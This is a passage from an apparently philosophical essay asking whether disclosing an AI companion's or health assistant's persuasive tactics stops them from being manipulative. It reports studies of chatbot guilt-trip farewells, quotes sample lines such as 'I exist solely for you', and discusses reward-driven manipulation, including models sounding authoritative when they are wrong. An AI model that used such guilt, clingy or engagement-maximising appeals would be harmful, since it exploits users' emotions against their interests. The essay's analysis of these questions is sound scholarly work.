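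HKUST (2010) describes an experiment in which some participants had five seconds to answer each question about the leaflet and the store, while others had unlimited time. The hurried group gave far more positive answers, including about the store's sincerity. Chan and Sengupta took the quick answers to show people's implicit, or automatic, attitudes and the slower ones to show their explicit attitudes after they had discounted the flattery. They concluded that the automatic liking remains alongside the considered judgement.

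In another experiment, participants chose between a coupon for the flattering store and one for a store whose leaflet had not flattered them. Among those who chose immediately, 54% took the flattering store's coupon, compared with 80% of those who came back to choose three days later. The samples may have been small, since one study in the series involved 55 students, according to HKUST's *The Business of Emotion*.

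In a third experiment, participants read that the store was expensive and had a limited range of clothes. This lowered their explicit opinion of the store but not their implicit one. The flattery had no effect on participants who had written about one of their good qualities before seeing the leaflet, and a stronger effect than usual on those who had written about something they wanted to change. Rudinow would expect this, because the flattery worked best on people who had just been reminded of a reason to feel bad about themselves.

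The American Marketing Association's *Even Phony Flattery Helps Close Deals* concluded that managers should flatter even customers they hardly know. The coupon experiment is less discouraging for customers than this advice suggests. People who chose immediately split almost evenly, so if the leaflets were otherwise equally appealing, the flattery gave the store little advantage while people still had its motive in mind. The advantage appeared three days later, when the pleasant impression had probably lasted better than the reasons for distrusting it. The five-second limit may have worked similarly, by giving people no time to apply what they knew.

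The experiments show that people can recognise a tactic and still be influenced by it later, but not that it works while they have it clearly in mind. Susser and colleagues could say that the influence had become hidden again by the third day. A companion app that admitted only on the day of installation that it flatters its users might therefore lose very little of its influence over them.

### Saying goodbye to a chatbot

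Farewell messages put pressure on people while they are deciding whether to leave, so they have no time to forget. De Freitas and colleagues found that the rate of emotional farewells varied widely among the five companion apps that used them. Chai used an emotional tactic in 13.5% of its replies, Character.ai in 26.5%, Replika in 31%, Talkie in 57% and PolyBuzz in 59%. The most common tactic, about a third of the total, was to complain that the user was leaving too soon. About 16% of the manipulative replies hinted at something the user would miss, and 13% described the chatbot physically holding the user back or refusing to let them go.

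The AI model GPT-4o played the user in these conversations and said goodbye after only four exchanges. The figures therefore show how the apps respond to new users, and the apps may respond quite differently to someone who has confided in them for a year. In three other sets of chatbot conversations, only 11.5% to 23.2% contained a farewell, although the rate rose above half in some of the longest. People who talk to chatbots most are therefore the most likely to see these messages.

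In the live-chat experiment, people sent an average of 0.9 further messages after the needy message ("I exist solely for you, remember?"), compared with 0.2 after a neutral goodbye and 3.6 after the teaser about one more thing. In a follow-up with 1,160 people, the teaser worked just as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen, so its effect did not depend on an established relationship.

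Many participants noticed the pressure. Among those who replied to the needy message, about a fifth objected. One wrote, "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol". More than half replied politely, and some reassured the chatbot. One participant posted a screenshot on Reddit, where commenters called the chatbot clingy and possessive. Another participant in the study compared it there to a former girlfriend who had threatened suicide if he left her.

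To measure resentment, the researchers had 1,137 new people read a short written exchange that ended with one of the same messages or a neutral one. People rated all five tactics as more manipulative than the neutral message, but resented some more than others. On a 100-point scale, their intention to stop using the app averaged 70 after the needy message and 46 after the neutral one, and their intention to criticise it to others averaged 62 and 35. The teaser had held people longest, and they recognised it as manipulative, but its averages of 43 and 36 were not statistically different from those for the neutral message.

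These were different people from the ones who stayed, and they were answering questions about manipulation. Nobody asked the people who followed up the teaser whether they had seen through it at the time. Together, the results make it likely that some of them had, but don't prove it.

The ratings are also evidence of how people use the word "manipulative". The needy message is a very obvious emotional appeal, and people still called it manipulative. Susser and colleagues could reply that the chatbot hid the fact that its operator profits when people stay, but the companion app that announces its tactics does disclose this.

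### When the assistant admits it

That app's "I'll miss you" exerts only mild pressure, so it is debatable whether it counts as manipulation on a pressure account. The case is clearer on Rudinow's account. When the assistant says that it will use these words "because that makes people stay", it tells the user that they were chosen for their effect on people like her. If they have that effect because people are lonely or hate to seem unkind, the operator is playing on a supposed weakness. The assistant's candour doesn't change this, so on this view the app is openly trying to manipulate her.

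Whether the app manipulates her depends on why she stays. If she stays out of guilt, even though she knows the guilt is silly, she is like the daughter in Cohen's example, and the app has manipulated her. Cohen's concession about guilt suggests that the announcement will make this happen less often. The announcement might weaken a teaser less, since a user who knows that the assistant is holding back a secret to keep her there may still want to hear it.

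## The view that manipulation impairs reasoning, whether or not it is seen

When the daughter knowingly gives in to her mother's guilt trip, her reasoning is plausibly impaired, because she acts on guilt that she has no good reason to feel. Many philosophers think this kind of impairment makes an influence manipulative, whether or not the person notices it. If they are right, disclosure prevents manipulation only when it corrects the impairment, and some impairments are much easier to correct than others.

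### Going around reason

In the simplest version of this view, manipulators bypass people's reasoning altogether. Suppose a cinema flashed "Drink Coke" on the screen too briefly for anyone to notice, and the audience then bought Coke without thinking about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as a clear case of manipulation, though it adds that subliminal advertising almost certainly works far less well than people imagine.

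Disclosure would help a lot here. If the cinema announced the trick before the film, a customer who found herself wanting a Coke could stop and ask whether she was thirsty. The screen would still have caused the urge, but her reasoning would now have some influence on whether she bought the drink.

If manipulation had to bypass reasoning completely, hardly any conversation could be manipulative, because almost nothing has that effect. None of the ten everyday tactics on the encyclopedia's list does, and a chatbot is especially unlikely to, because it works through language. A user has to understand "I'll miss you" before the words can affect her, and she usually gives them some thought, if only to decide that it would be unkind to leave.

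A looser version counts every non-rational influence as manipulation. This includes guilt trips, but also much that seems harmless. Showing a smoker a photograph of a diseased lung may tell him nothing new, yet it is not obviously manipulative. A teacher who asks a bully to imagine being his own victim appeals more to feeling than to fact. Disclosure makes no difference in these cases, because the teacher is still working on the bully's feelings even if she tells him she wants him to feel ashamed. Open manipulation is therefore possible on the looser version, but a good deal of honest moral persuasion also counts as manipulation.

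We could avoid this problem by counting fitting emotions as rational, since fear is a sensible response to a real danger. That seems right, but the encyclopedia points out that we would then have to say which emotional appeals are fitting. This is nearly the question the idea of bypassing was supposed to answer.

Douglas (2026) takes a related but more discriminating view in work on mental rights. *Protecting Minds* defends a right against actions that significantly alter people's mental states through processes that don't respond to reasons for or against the change. If someone slips a drug into your drink that makes you sad, your sadness doesn't respond to a reason, as sadness at a friend's bad news does. Telling you about the drug after you have swallowed it would not change that. Douglas is not defining manipulation, but the example shows that an influence can be insensitive to a person's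 reasons even when she knows all about it.

### Making reasoning worse

Most recent accounts hold that manipulation makes reasoning worse rather than bypassing it. They disagree about what "worse" means, and therefore about what a disclosure would have to correct.

In his 2016 book *The Ethics of Influence*, Cass Sunstein counts an influence as manipulative to the extent that it does not sufficiently engage or appeal to people's capacity for reflection and deliberation. In *Manipulation* (2025), he doubts that any single definition covers every case and offers two, but his chapter *Evaluating Manipulation* still gives loss of agency as one of the main reasons manipulation is wrong. If engaging people's capacity for reflection only means giving them a chance to reflect, an announcement does that, and fully transparent influence will almost never be manipulative. But a user can reflect, conclude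 that she ought to go to bed, and stay in the conversation anyway. If her reflection must also govern her choice, disclosure may not be enough to prevent manipulation.

Jason Hanna suggests that manipulation, or at least some of it, is the intentional use of non-rational means that make the target's deliberation worse. Showing a smoker a photograph of a diseased lung is not this kind of manipulation if it makes him take seriously a danger he used to dismiss. On this view, disclosure helps only as much as it improves the target's deliberation, and it may not improve it.

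Moti Gorin, whose case of the recovering alcoholic appeared earlier, holds that manipulation is influence that "deliberately fails to track reasons", even if the target reasons perfectly well. For example, a financial adviser might give a client sound arguments for buying a fund, but he would have argued for whichever fund paid him the highest commission. The client may reason well, yet Gorin's account seems to imply that the adviser manipulates him. Disclosing the commission might protect the client, who could get a second opinion, but it would apparently still be manipulation, because the adviser would be choosing his arguments in the same way.

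Massimo Renzo (2025), whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, thinks that manipulators need their victims' reasoning and exploit it. They interfere with their victims' efforts to respond to reasons, so that the victims either fail to do what they have reason to do or do it for the wrong reason. Getting a friend to see a doctor by making him envious of a fitter colleague can therefore be manipulation, even though he should see a doctor. Disclosing the tactic would repair this only if it led him to act on the right reason, his health.

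The remaining accounts treat manipulation as a kind of trickery, with lying as a special case. Noggle's *Manipulative Actions* defines it as an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals that govern them. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it does not suit the situation, and attention if it dwells on something that matters little to the choice. Anne Barnhill proposes a similar definition but adds that the person falls short in a way that is typically, or in the circumstances probably, against her interests. Claudia Mills says a manipulator offers "bad reasons, disguised as good". On all three accounts, disclosure works if it corrects the faulty state or exposes the bad reason as bad.

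### Why an admitted trick ought to fail

This talk of disguise suggests an argument for the conceptual claim. A shop assistant tells a customer that there are only two coats left, although there are forty in the storeroom. The customer takes the shortage as a reason to hurry. If the assistant then says, "There are forty in the back. I say there are two just to rush people," the customer knows she no longer has a reason to hurry.

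The same argument applies to any trick. A trick gets someone to treat a bad reason as a good one, and a complete disclosure of the trick includes the fact that the reason is bad. Anyone who understands the disclosure will stop treating the reason as good, so the trick will fail. If the customer buys the coat anyway, it must be because she likes it. A defender of the hidden-influence view would agree about the coat, but simply because the customer can see what is going on. The trickery argument depends on the psychological claim that people abandon mental states once they learn that the states are baseless.

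One weakness is that a manipulator can be fully candid without admitting that the reason is bad. The mother in Cohen's story may sincerely believe that her daughter owes her obedience. She could say, "I am trying to make you feel guilty, because you ought to feel guilty." This discloses her purpose and her tactic, and as far as she knows, the disclosure is complete. If she is wrong about what her daughter owes her, the guilt is still a bad reason, but the announcement doesn't help the daughter see that.

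A bigger weakness is that some mental states persist even when we know they are mistaken. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length end in arrowheads that point in opposite directions, and one line looks longer than the other even after you have measured both. Someone with a phobia of spiders can know that a spider is harmless and still be unable to pick it up. Philosophers call such emotions recalcitrant because they persist in people who sincerely judge that there is nothing to be afraid of, guilty about, or angry at.

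People usually give up a belief once they fully accept that it is false. Someone who accepts that there are forty coats in the storeroom, for example, can't easily go on believing that there are two. The argument therefore works well against lies and other tricks that depend on false beliefs, but less well against tricks that depend on emotions, desires or attention, which are all possible targets of manipulation on Noggle's early account. Sunstein describes a campaign advert that sets ugly photographs of an opponent to terrifying music, while an announcer reads accurate quotations taken out of context. A voter who looks up the quotations can put them back in context, but the music may still make her uneasy even if she knows why it is there.

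Noggle's later work helps explain what happens to people in this position. In *Pressure, trickery, and a unified account of manipulation*, he argues that manipulative pressure works only if the target acts akratically, that is, against her own better judgement. His 2025 book develops this into what he calls the Mistake Account, on which manipulation works by inducing either a faulty mental state, as in his earlier view, or an akratic choice, both of which he counts as mistakes.

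Suppose a user stays in a companion app because she thinks leaving would hurt the assistant. If the assistant convinces her that it has no feelings to hurt, she may still feel guilty and stay, even though she thinks she is being silly. The disclosure has corrected her false belief, but she is now making a different mistake by acting against her better judgement. On the Mistake Account, an assistant that relies on this mistake is manipulating her openly, so the conceptual claim is false.

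It is more doubtful that all manipulative pressure works through akrasia, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Cohen has questioned this. Parents who buy a phone to stop their teenager's nagging may be making a sensible trade. The parent who agrees to the camping trip is right to go, so he makes no mistake. If these are cases of manipulation, Noggle's account does not cover them. But the account only has to be right about some cases to show that a person can see through a trick and still fall for it.

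### Knowing and correcting

Full transparency lets a user know about an influence, but to cancel it she must also be able to correct for it. Someone who knows that her bathroom scales read two kilos too heavy can subtract two kilos, but if she knows only that they are wrong, she can't correct the reading. Even when she knows the size of the error, she may not be able to correct for it. A nervous flyer may know exactly how safe the plane is, and so how exaggerated her fear is, and still be unable to board.

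A 2012 Facebook experiment shows how hard it can be to know the size of an influence. As Sunstein describes it, the company altered the feeds of 689,003 users for a week, so that some saw fewer positive posts and others saw fewer negative ones. Each group wrote fewer posts of the kind it saw less of. If Facebook had told everyone what it was doing and why, a user who felt gloomy that week would have known that her feed might be partly responsible, but not whether it accounted for most of her gloom or none of it. Facebook could not have told her, because it knew only the average effect on large groups. To correct for its effect on her mood, she would have needed to know how she would have felt with an ordinary feed.

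People can also overcorrect. A patient who learns that her doctor worded a warning to frighten her may decide to ignore the danger altogether, in which case the disclosure has replaced one error with another. On Hanna's account, this would be no improvement if the patient deliberated as badly as before. It might still be an improvement in other ways, since the error would be her own.

Emotional framing, or presenting the same facts in a way that arouses a particular feeling, shows especially clearly that knowing about an influence is different from correcting for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites evidence that patients are more likely to choose an operation if their doctors describe it as having a 90% survival rate rather than a 10% fatality rate. Anyone who knows about this effect can subtract either figure from 100% to get the other. They then have all the information, but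 90% may still sound comforting and 10% may still sound frightening.

Some defenders of nudges reply that doctors have to describe a risk one way or another, so they can't be manipulating patients merely by choosing how. The encyclopedia gives a counterexample. Jones, on a crowded train to a job interview, is bound to bump into people, but that does not entitle him to bump a rival candidate out of the door. The example refutes the claim that an unavoidable kind of influence is always innocent, but it doesn't show that every deliberate choice of words is like a shove. A doctor may deliberately choose the figure that will give a particular patient the most accurate sense of the risk, which improves the patient's reasoning.

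Experiments are needed to find out how often people correct for an influence after learning about it. The conceptual claim fails on most of these accounts if anyone ever knows about an influence and cannot correct for it.

### Three appeals from a health assistant

Suppose an AI health assistant is trying to get a user to book a screening test. Among people like her, 4 in 1,000 will die of the disease within ten years if they skip the test, and 3 in 1,000 if they take it. The assistant could appeal to her emotions in any of the following ways.

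It could give her both figures and say, "That's a small risk, but it is worth a little worry." She would then worry a little, which is about right.

It could instead say, "People who skip this test are a third more likely to die of the disease," next to a photograph of a family at a graveside. The sentence is true, since 4 is a third more than 3, but this presentation frightens her much more than the figures warrant.

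Or the AI could tell her, "I've worked so hard on your health plan. If you skip this test, you'll be letting me down." Even if the AI has no feelings and can't be let down, she feels guilty.

In each case, full disclosure would include whatever the assistant left out. After the alarming message, the assistant would give both figures and explain that it chose the wording and the photograph to scare her. After the guilt appeal, it would say that it cannot feel let down and that it uses the line because people who feel guilty make bookings. Assuming each appeal changes what she does, the table shows whether it manipulates her before and after disclosure.

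| What makes an influence manipulative | Fear in proportion | The same risk framed to alarm | Guilt towards the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| It bypasses deliberation | Before: no. After: no. | Before: no. After: no. | Before: no. After: no. |
| It works by non-rational means | Before: yes, if feeling adds anything to the figures. After: the same. | Before: yes. After: yes, if fear still moves her. | Before: yes. After: yes, if guilt still moves her. |
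| It fails to engage reflection | Before: no. After: no. | Before: yes, to a degree. After: no, unless reflection must govern her choice. | Before: yes. After: no, unless reflection must govern her choice. |
| It uses non-rational means that make deliberation worse | Before: no. After: no. | Before: yes, if she ends up too frightened. After: yes, while the excess fear distorts her thinking. | Before: yes. After: yes, while the guilt distorts her thinking. |
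| It deliberately fails to track reasons | Before: no. After: no. | Before: yes. After: probably still yes. | Before: yes. After: probably still yes. |
| It exploits her agency so that she falls short of her reasons | Before: no. After: no. | Before: yes. After: yes, if she still acts on the excess fear. | Before: yes. After: yes, if guilt is still why she books. |
| It induces a faulty mental state or another mistake | Before: no. After: no. | Before: yes. After: yes, if the excess fear lasts and she acts on it. | Before: yes. After: yes, if the guilt lasts and she acts on it. |

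Only the crudest account of manipulation counts the proportionate appeal to worry as manipulative. The assistant can say, "I mention worry because it helps people remember to book," without giving the user any reason to worry less. The appeal would be just as acceptable without this explanation, so the assistant's openness is not what keeps it from being manipulative.

Noggle describes two conditions that the political theorist Keith Dowding considers enough to rule out manipulation in an emotional appeal. The speaker must genuinely feel the emotion, and whatever causes it in the listener must also have caused it in the speaker. A politician breaks the second condition if he makes voters afraid of immigrants as criminals when his own fear is that immigrants will vote for his opponents. An assistant without feelings can't satisfy either condition, however measured its warning. It may still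 not be manipulating anyone, because Dowding doesn't present the conditions as necessary. A reasonable substitute would be to ask whether the people who designed the warning are worried about the disease for the reasons they give. An insurer that cared only about the cost of treatment would fail this test if it had its assistant talk about bereaved families.

The alarming message misleads the user with a statistic and frightens her with a photograph, and disclosure is better at countering the statistic. Once she has both figures, she can see that "a third more likely" means one extra death in 1,000. But the photograph's effect does not depend on a mistake about numbers, so she may still picture her own family at a graveside after doing the arithmetic.

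The accounts differ if the user was too complacent to begin with. Suppose she thought that the disease happened only to other people, and the photograph frightened her just enough to give her an accurate sense of the risk. Hanna would have no reason to call this manipulation, because the user's deliberation has improved. On Gorin's account it probably is manipulation if the assistant shows everyone the same photograph regardless of what they need to hear. On Noggle's early account, the answer depends on whether the assistant, or its designer, meant to cause the amount of fear they thought appropriate. A disclosure could even leave the user worse off by giving her an excuse to stop worrying again.

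The guilt appeal is an odd case because it may lead the user to do something that is good for her. Renzo's account handles this best: she has a reason to take the test, but she takes it for the wrong reason. The appeal also meets Barnhill's condition about self-interest, because unwarranted guilt is typically bad for people even when it leads them to a clinic.

Sunstein lists a similar appeal among his test cases. A father asks his adult child to visit him, saying that he raised the child for all those years and may not live much longer. This is partly an honest reason to visit, because he may well be old and lonely, and the child may owe him something. The assistant has no such reason to give. If it admits this and the user laughs and books the test for the sake of her health, she has reasoned well and the attempt at manipulation has failed. But she may book it because she still can't bear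 to disappoint the assistant, in which case her reasoning is still impaired even though it told her the truth.

### Which reasons count?

Every account that describes manipulation as making reasoning worse needs a standard of good reasoning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says there are too many to choose from, because reasons can be objective or subjective, moral or prudential, and so on. Suppose the user has thought about the test and would rather not know whether she is ill. Her doctor thinks this is a poor reason to skip it. If the assistant frightens her into changing her mind, it is hard to say whether it has damaged or improved her reasoning until we know whose view of her reasons to accept.

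This objection matters less in some cases than in others. Guilt towards a machine that cannot be hurt is a bad reason to act by almost anyone's standards, including the user's own once she understands what the machine is, so we can condemn the guilt appeal without a complete theory of reasons. Barnhill has argued that in practical ethics it is often enough to identify the feature of an influence that prompted the complaint and ask whether that feature is a problem. The case of the user who would rather not know is harder, because the choice of standard affects the verdict.

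Hanna prefers an objective standard, on which bad reasons are bad whatever anyone thinks of them. This risks letting critics accuse someone of falling for manipulation whenever she chooses something they wouldn't. The encyclopedia describes a similar complaint that Sarah Skwire made about *Phishing for Phools*, a book on manipulative marketing by the economists George Akerlof and Robert Shiller. Skwire thought Akerlof and Shiller showed contempt for the decisions of people poorer than themselves.

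James Fishkin's definition, which Noggle quotes, relies more on the target's own judgement. Someone manipulates a person if he exposes her to a message meant to change her views in a way she would not accept if she thought about it under good conditions. Under this definition, a user's preference not to know counts, provided she would keep it after thinking it over. The definition also suits the question about disclosure, because a disclosure can only prompt her to correct what she herself would recognise as a fault. Its weakness is that influence can change people's standards too. After a year with a companion app, a user may sincerely believe that she owes it her loyalty. Telling her about the app's tactics will not then make her guilt seem inappropriate to her, so "good conditions" would have to include some distance from the app.

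The other option is to use the manipulator's own standards, as Noggle did in 1996. On that view, a manipulator tries to make someone fall short of ideals that the manipulator accepts. According to *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, this has the advantage of avoiding long disputes about autonomy, freedom and rationality, and it makes manipulation resemble lying, since a liar says what he believes to be false. It also explains why the mother who sincerely thinks her daughter should feel guilty may not be a manipulator, though many people would call her one.

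The manipulator's standards are harder to identify when no single person is responsible. Noggle observes that dozens of people may work on one campaign advert, and they may not agree about whether its message is a good reason to vote for anyone. Similarly, engineers, medical advisers and marketers all work on a health assistant. If its developers rewarded whatever wording produced the most bookings, it may have learned to say "you'll be letting me down" without anyone considering whether that was a good reason to take the test.

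## The view that manipulation is indifference to reasons, and explanations as a means of it

When a health assistant learns in training to appeal to users' guilt, perhaps nobody meant to mislead them. If manipulation requires a bad intention, it is then hard to identify a manipulator. On Klenk's indifference view, influence is manipulative when the manipulator has no concern with showing people the reasons they have. The manipulator need not want to trick anyone or damage anyone's reasoning.

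### The two conditions

Klenk gives his definition in the paper that attacks the hidden-influence view. One person aims to manipulate another if and only if:

1. she aims to get him to do, think or feel something by some method, and
2. she disregards whether the method reveals to him any reasons he may have to do, think or feel it.

A typical manipulator thinks, roughly, "I want you to do this, so I'll use this method, and I would use it even if it didn't show you your reasons to act." This thought need not be conscious.

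The second condition does not depend on whether the target has good reasons, or on whether the manipulator hopes that he does. A salesman may believe that a car would suit his customer and still sell it by a method that gives the customer no information about the car.

Klenk later rephrased the definition in *Algorithmic transparency and manipulation* (2023), which defines manipulation as influence that aims to be effective but whose means the influencer did not choose in order to reveal reasons. He also stopped calling it "careless" influence, because manipulators often plan with great care. His chapter *Manipulation, injustice, and technology* (2022) compares manipulation to bullshit in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense. Unlike a liar, who wants you to believe something false, a bullshitter doesn't care whether what he says is true.

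### A salesman, a politician and a chatbot

The car salesman who asks what a customer's colleagues will think meets both conditions. He wants to sell the more expensive car, and he would have appealed to the customer's pride even if doing so didn't help the customer judge whether to buy it. He meets both conditions whether or not the customer realizes what he is doing.

Suppose another salesman reads out accurate figures for the car's fuel consumption to a customer. He is persuading her if he does this because the figures show what the car will cost to run, but he is manipulating her if he does it only because it helps him close sales, and would switch to flattery if that closed more.

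Klenk accepts this, though it may seem harsh. In a blog post, *Rethinking Manipulation* (2024), he discusses Moti Gorin's case of a politician who gives voters rational arguments only because she thinks doing so is the most likely way to win. Klenk thinks she still seems to be acting manipulatively, since she cares only whether her tactics work.

A voter might suspect that a politician makes her arguments only to win, but check them and find that they are good. It would be odd to say that she has manipulated him. He has a reason to distrust her, because she would drop the arguments as soon as something else polled better, but so far she has given him only what an honest politician would have given him.

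Klenk can soften this result, because his definition covers manipulative action and leaves open what it takes to be manipulated. The 2022 chapter proposes that someone's behaviour is manipulated if and only if an injustice explains it in the right way. Othello could complain about Iago's scheming even if Desdemona had been unfaithful, since he would have reached a true belief in a bad way. It is at least doubtful that the politician does her voters an injustice by giving them good arguments from a bad motive. If she does them no injustice, she acts manipulatively but her voters are not manipulated.

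The companion app is an easier case. When the assistant announces that it will say "I'll miss you" because that makes people stay, it describes a choice of method that fits the second condition almost exactly. On Klenk's view, the assistant comes close to admitting manipulation, even though the same announcement clears it of manipulation on the hidden-influence view.

### Why openness does not help by itself

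Klenk's *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2024) adds two cases of open manipulation. An estate agent fills a house with the smell of fresh cookies, and the buyers know exactly why. A company makes a subscription so tiring to cancel that people give up, a design known as a "roach motel". A customer on her fourth cancellation screen knows what the company is up to, but her knowledge doesn't change why the company built the screens. (The roach motel is the weaker example, since it obstructs people more than it influences what they want.)

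A disclosure is a separate act, so Klenk's conditions apply to it separately. If the operator of the companion app added the announcement to help users decide whether to stay, the announcement is not manipulative, but the "I'll miss you" that follows it still is. If the operator added it because candour makes people more likely to stay, both are manipulative.

The announcement of the operator's profit gives the user a reason to be wary of staying. But Klenk's original condition concerns whether the assistant cares about revealing her reasons *for* staying, and being honest about the profit doesn't reveal any. The assistant would do better by that standard if it said, "You told me that talking before bed helps you sleep," provided it would not have said this had the claim been false or irrelevant. It could say this without disclosing anything about its tactics.

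An assistant that cared about the user's reasons would often be open anyway, because who profits from a conversation is relevant to whether she should continue it. Its openness would result from the right motive but could not replace it. In the 2023 paper, Klenk adopts what he calls a narrow reading, on which only the influencer's motives count. A sincere attempt to reveal reasons is then not manipulative even if it fails, and an attempt to do something else is manipulative even if it happens to reveal reasons. The conceptual claim is false on this view, because a user can understand all four disclosures while the assistant still chooses its words only for their effect.

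The narrow reading fits guilt trips awkwardly. Klenk says his account covers Mike, whose daughter cancelled her trip to New York. But Mike may well have started out trying to reveal a reason, her parents' fear, in which case the account fits him only later, when he keeps up the guilt trip because it is working.

### The objection that nearly everything counts

Klenk acknowledges that much ordinary parenting is manipulative on his view. A father who turns putting on shoes into a race may know that his daughter has an excellent reason to put them on, but he chooses the race because it gets the shoes on. The view also applies to many sales and to nudges that officials design for people's own good without trying to improve their understanding.

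He replies that manipulation is not always wrong. He suspects that it is often permissible with young children, and he wants a definition that leaves open whether a given case is wrong. This is consistent, but it makes "manipulative" less useful as a complaint. A user who learns that her companion app is manipulative in the same sense as the father with the shoes still has to find out whether the app has done anything wrong.

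The reply also does not help with influences that hardly anyone would call manipulation, even permissible manipulation. Dressing up for a job interview, which Klenk agrees is not manipulation, seems to meet both his conditions. Many candidates wear a suit just because suits get people hired, and would wear one even if it showed the panel no reason to hire them, though some may wear one to show that they take the job seriously.

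One of Klenk's suggestions would narrow the view. Because people usually have several motives, he proposes that influencers can avoid manipulating even if revealing reasons is not their only or main aim. That aim must help cause their choice of method, and do so robustly enough that they would have made the same choice in a range of other circumstances. A company could then profit from its messages without manipulating anyone, as long as a concern for users' reasons reliably affects which messages it sends.

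His example is Headspace, a meditation app that sends "Mindful Moments" notifications. The test is whether the designers would have chosen these notifications even if the notifications had not revealed any reason to be mindful. If the designers would still have chosen them because they bring people back to the app, the notifications are manipulative. (Klenk's paper has the answers reversed.) The test works in principle, but an outsider would need to know what the designers would have done in a situation that never arose. In *Rethinking Manipulation*, Klenk still lists the risk of classifying too many generative AI systems as manipulative among the main challenges for his view.

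### Who is indifferent when the influencer is a machine?

A company that uses AI to influence people often does not choose the words. In A/B testing, a website shows different designs to different visitors to see which sells more, and some software automatically installs the winner. A shop owner who turns this feature on may end up with a manipulative design she has never seen. She did not intend to trick anyone, so she is not a manipulator if manipulation is a kind of trickery. Klenk still counts her as one because she wanted more sales and did not care how the software got them.

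Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (2024), a blog post by the philosophers who wrote "Manipulative Machines", imagines a more careful deployer, an engineer at Instagram who wants to show people videos and adverts that interest them. Her algorithm measures interest by viewing time and clicks. After some training, it shows Americans of all political views extreme right-wing videos calling for insurrection, alongside adverts for guns. Some viewers like the videos and others watch in horror, but both groups keep watching and clicking. The engineer had no idea this would happen. Someone or something seems to have manipulated the horrified viewers, but it doesn't seem to be her.

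The post shows that a definition of manipulation is too broad if it drops intentions and counts anything that gets around people's rational decision-making. Daniel, who has been sober for three months, sees a stranger who looks like the ex-partner he used to drink with, and he suddenly wants to get drunk. The stranger has affected his desires without engaging his reason, but she has not manipulated him.

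The philosophers solve this by asking why the influence is there. The algorithm shows the videos partly because they tend to keep people watching more than they would rationally choose to. The effect of the stranger's face on Daniel is not why the face looks as it does. An algorithm can therefore manipulate people even if it has no intentions and its designers don't intend the manipulation.

Klenk offers a similar solution that replaces intention with function. YouTube's "watch next" feature has the function of keeping people watching, and revealing reasons plays no part in explaining what it offers them. Unlike Klenk's account, the "Manipulative Machines" account also requires the influence to bypass people's reasoning. Suppose an assistant gives clear, accurate advice only because such advice proved in training to keep customers. This would be manipulation on Klenk's account but not on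 the "Manipulative Machines" account, which seems more sensible here.

On both accounts, whether the system is manipulating people depends on why it says "I'll miss you." If the operator rewarded long conversations in training and the phrase survived because people kept typing after it, the system says it because of its effect on them, and is manipulating them. If the model picked the phrase up from novels and produces it whenever anyone says goodbye, its effect on users may not explain why it appears, just as the stranger's effect on Daniel does not explain why her face looks as it does. An explanation of the system would show the user which of these is true and so help her find out whether the system is manipulating her, but it would not stop the system from doing so.

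In his earlier paper, Klenk suspected that machines might be unable to avoid manipulation, because most of them could not understand causes, let alone reasons. If so, every attempt by a chatbot to influence anyone would be manipulative, however helpful it was. This conclusion is hard to defend for current chatbots, which can give a good account of the reasons for and against a screening test. We also need not accept it if a system's function can take the place of intention, since developers can train a system to give people reasons that stand up to scrutiny.

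Graff (2025), in *The Right to One's Own Reasons*, draws a different conclusion from the lack of intentions. He thinks standard accounts of manipulation assume a manipulative intention or attitude, which is often absent when algorithms choose what people see. He would rather ask how such influence affects people's autonomy than extend the word "manipulation" to cover it. A user who wants to know whether to worry about her app might lose little by asking about autonomy instead.

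### Incentives, intent, covertness and harm

Computer scientists need signs of manipulation they can look for in a system. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) examines four: incentives, intent, covertness and harm.

A system has an *incentive* to influence people in some way if doing so increases its reward in training. A video service that rewards its algorithm for viewing time gives it an incentive to lead people into a long series that they finish only because they have already spent hours on it. Chatbots have a similar incentive when developers train them on human approval. A model can win approval by being right, but also by sounding authoritative when it is wrong, if raters do not notice the error. Training on approval had already given chatbots an incentive to do something close to optimising their influence on users when Klenk described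 such optimisation in 2024 as a possible future development.

An incentive to manipulate does not prove manipulation, because a system may never learn to act on it. Manipulation can also occur without an incentive, since an untrained system could produce manipulative behaviour by chance. Carroll and colleagues therefore consider *intent*, which a system has if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. They stress that intent in this sense implies nothing about whether the system has a mind and does not relieve designers of responsibility.

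One test of intent they discuss is whether a system would change its behaviour if its actions had different effects. We could apply this to the companion app by having test users log off whenever the assistant said "I'll miss you" and stay when it mentioned tomorrow's weather. If the assistant switched to the weather after further training, this would be evidence that it selects whatever keeps users in the app. It would also be evidence of indifference in Klenk's sense, because a system that cared about users' reasons would not start talking about the weather just to keep them there.

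*Covertness* is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. Unlike Klenk, Carroll and colleagues think covertness is probably necessary for manipulation. They rely on the demarcation argument and use the person's meaningful assent to separate persuasion from coercion. The example of the mother's guilt trip is as much a problem for their version of the argument as for the original.

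They also point out that covertness is hard to measure. Users and designers may both be wrong about how a system works. Asking people whether a system changed their behaviour can itself prompt them to say yes. It is also unclear which kind of ignorance matters, since people may not know how the system makes decisions, how its developers trained it, or even that it is operating.

On one definition of *harm* that Carroll and colleagues discuss, an action harms someone if she would have been better off overall without it. To apply this definition to the companion app, we would need to know how the user would otherwise have spent the half hour and whether the conversation did her any good. They warn that in realistic cases, deciding which changes in people's beliefs and preferences are harmful is politically contentious.

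The fully transparent companion app has an incentive to keep the user talking and may have something like intent, and the user loses half an hour's sleep. Because the app isn't covert, Carroll and colleagues would probably not call it manipulative. But their other three signs still identify what is worrying about it. Two of them, incentive and intent, concern how the system selects its methods, as does Klenk's account.

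Someone is still responsible for what the system does. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests that we can attribute an intention to an AI based on the aims of its designers, its users or the product itself, or based on its foreseeable effects, as the law does in cases of negligence. An operator that rewards long conversations can foresee that its chatbot will learn to make it hard for users to leave. Even if the operator did not foresee this, it can hardly claim not to know about the tactic once the chatbot has begun announcing it to every user.

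### When the disclosed rules become the norm

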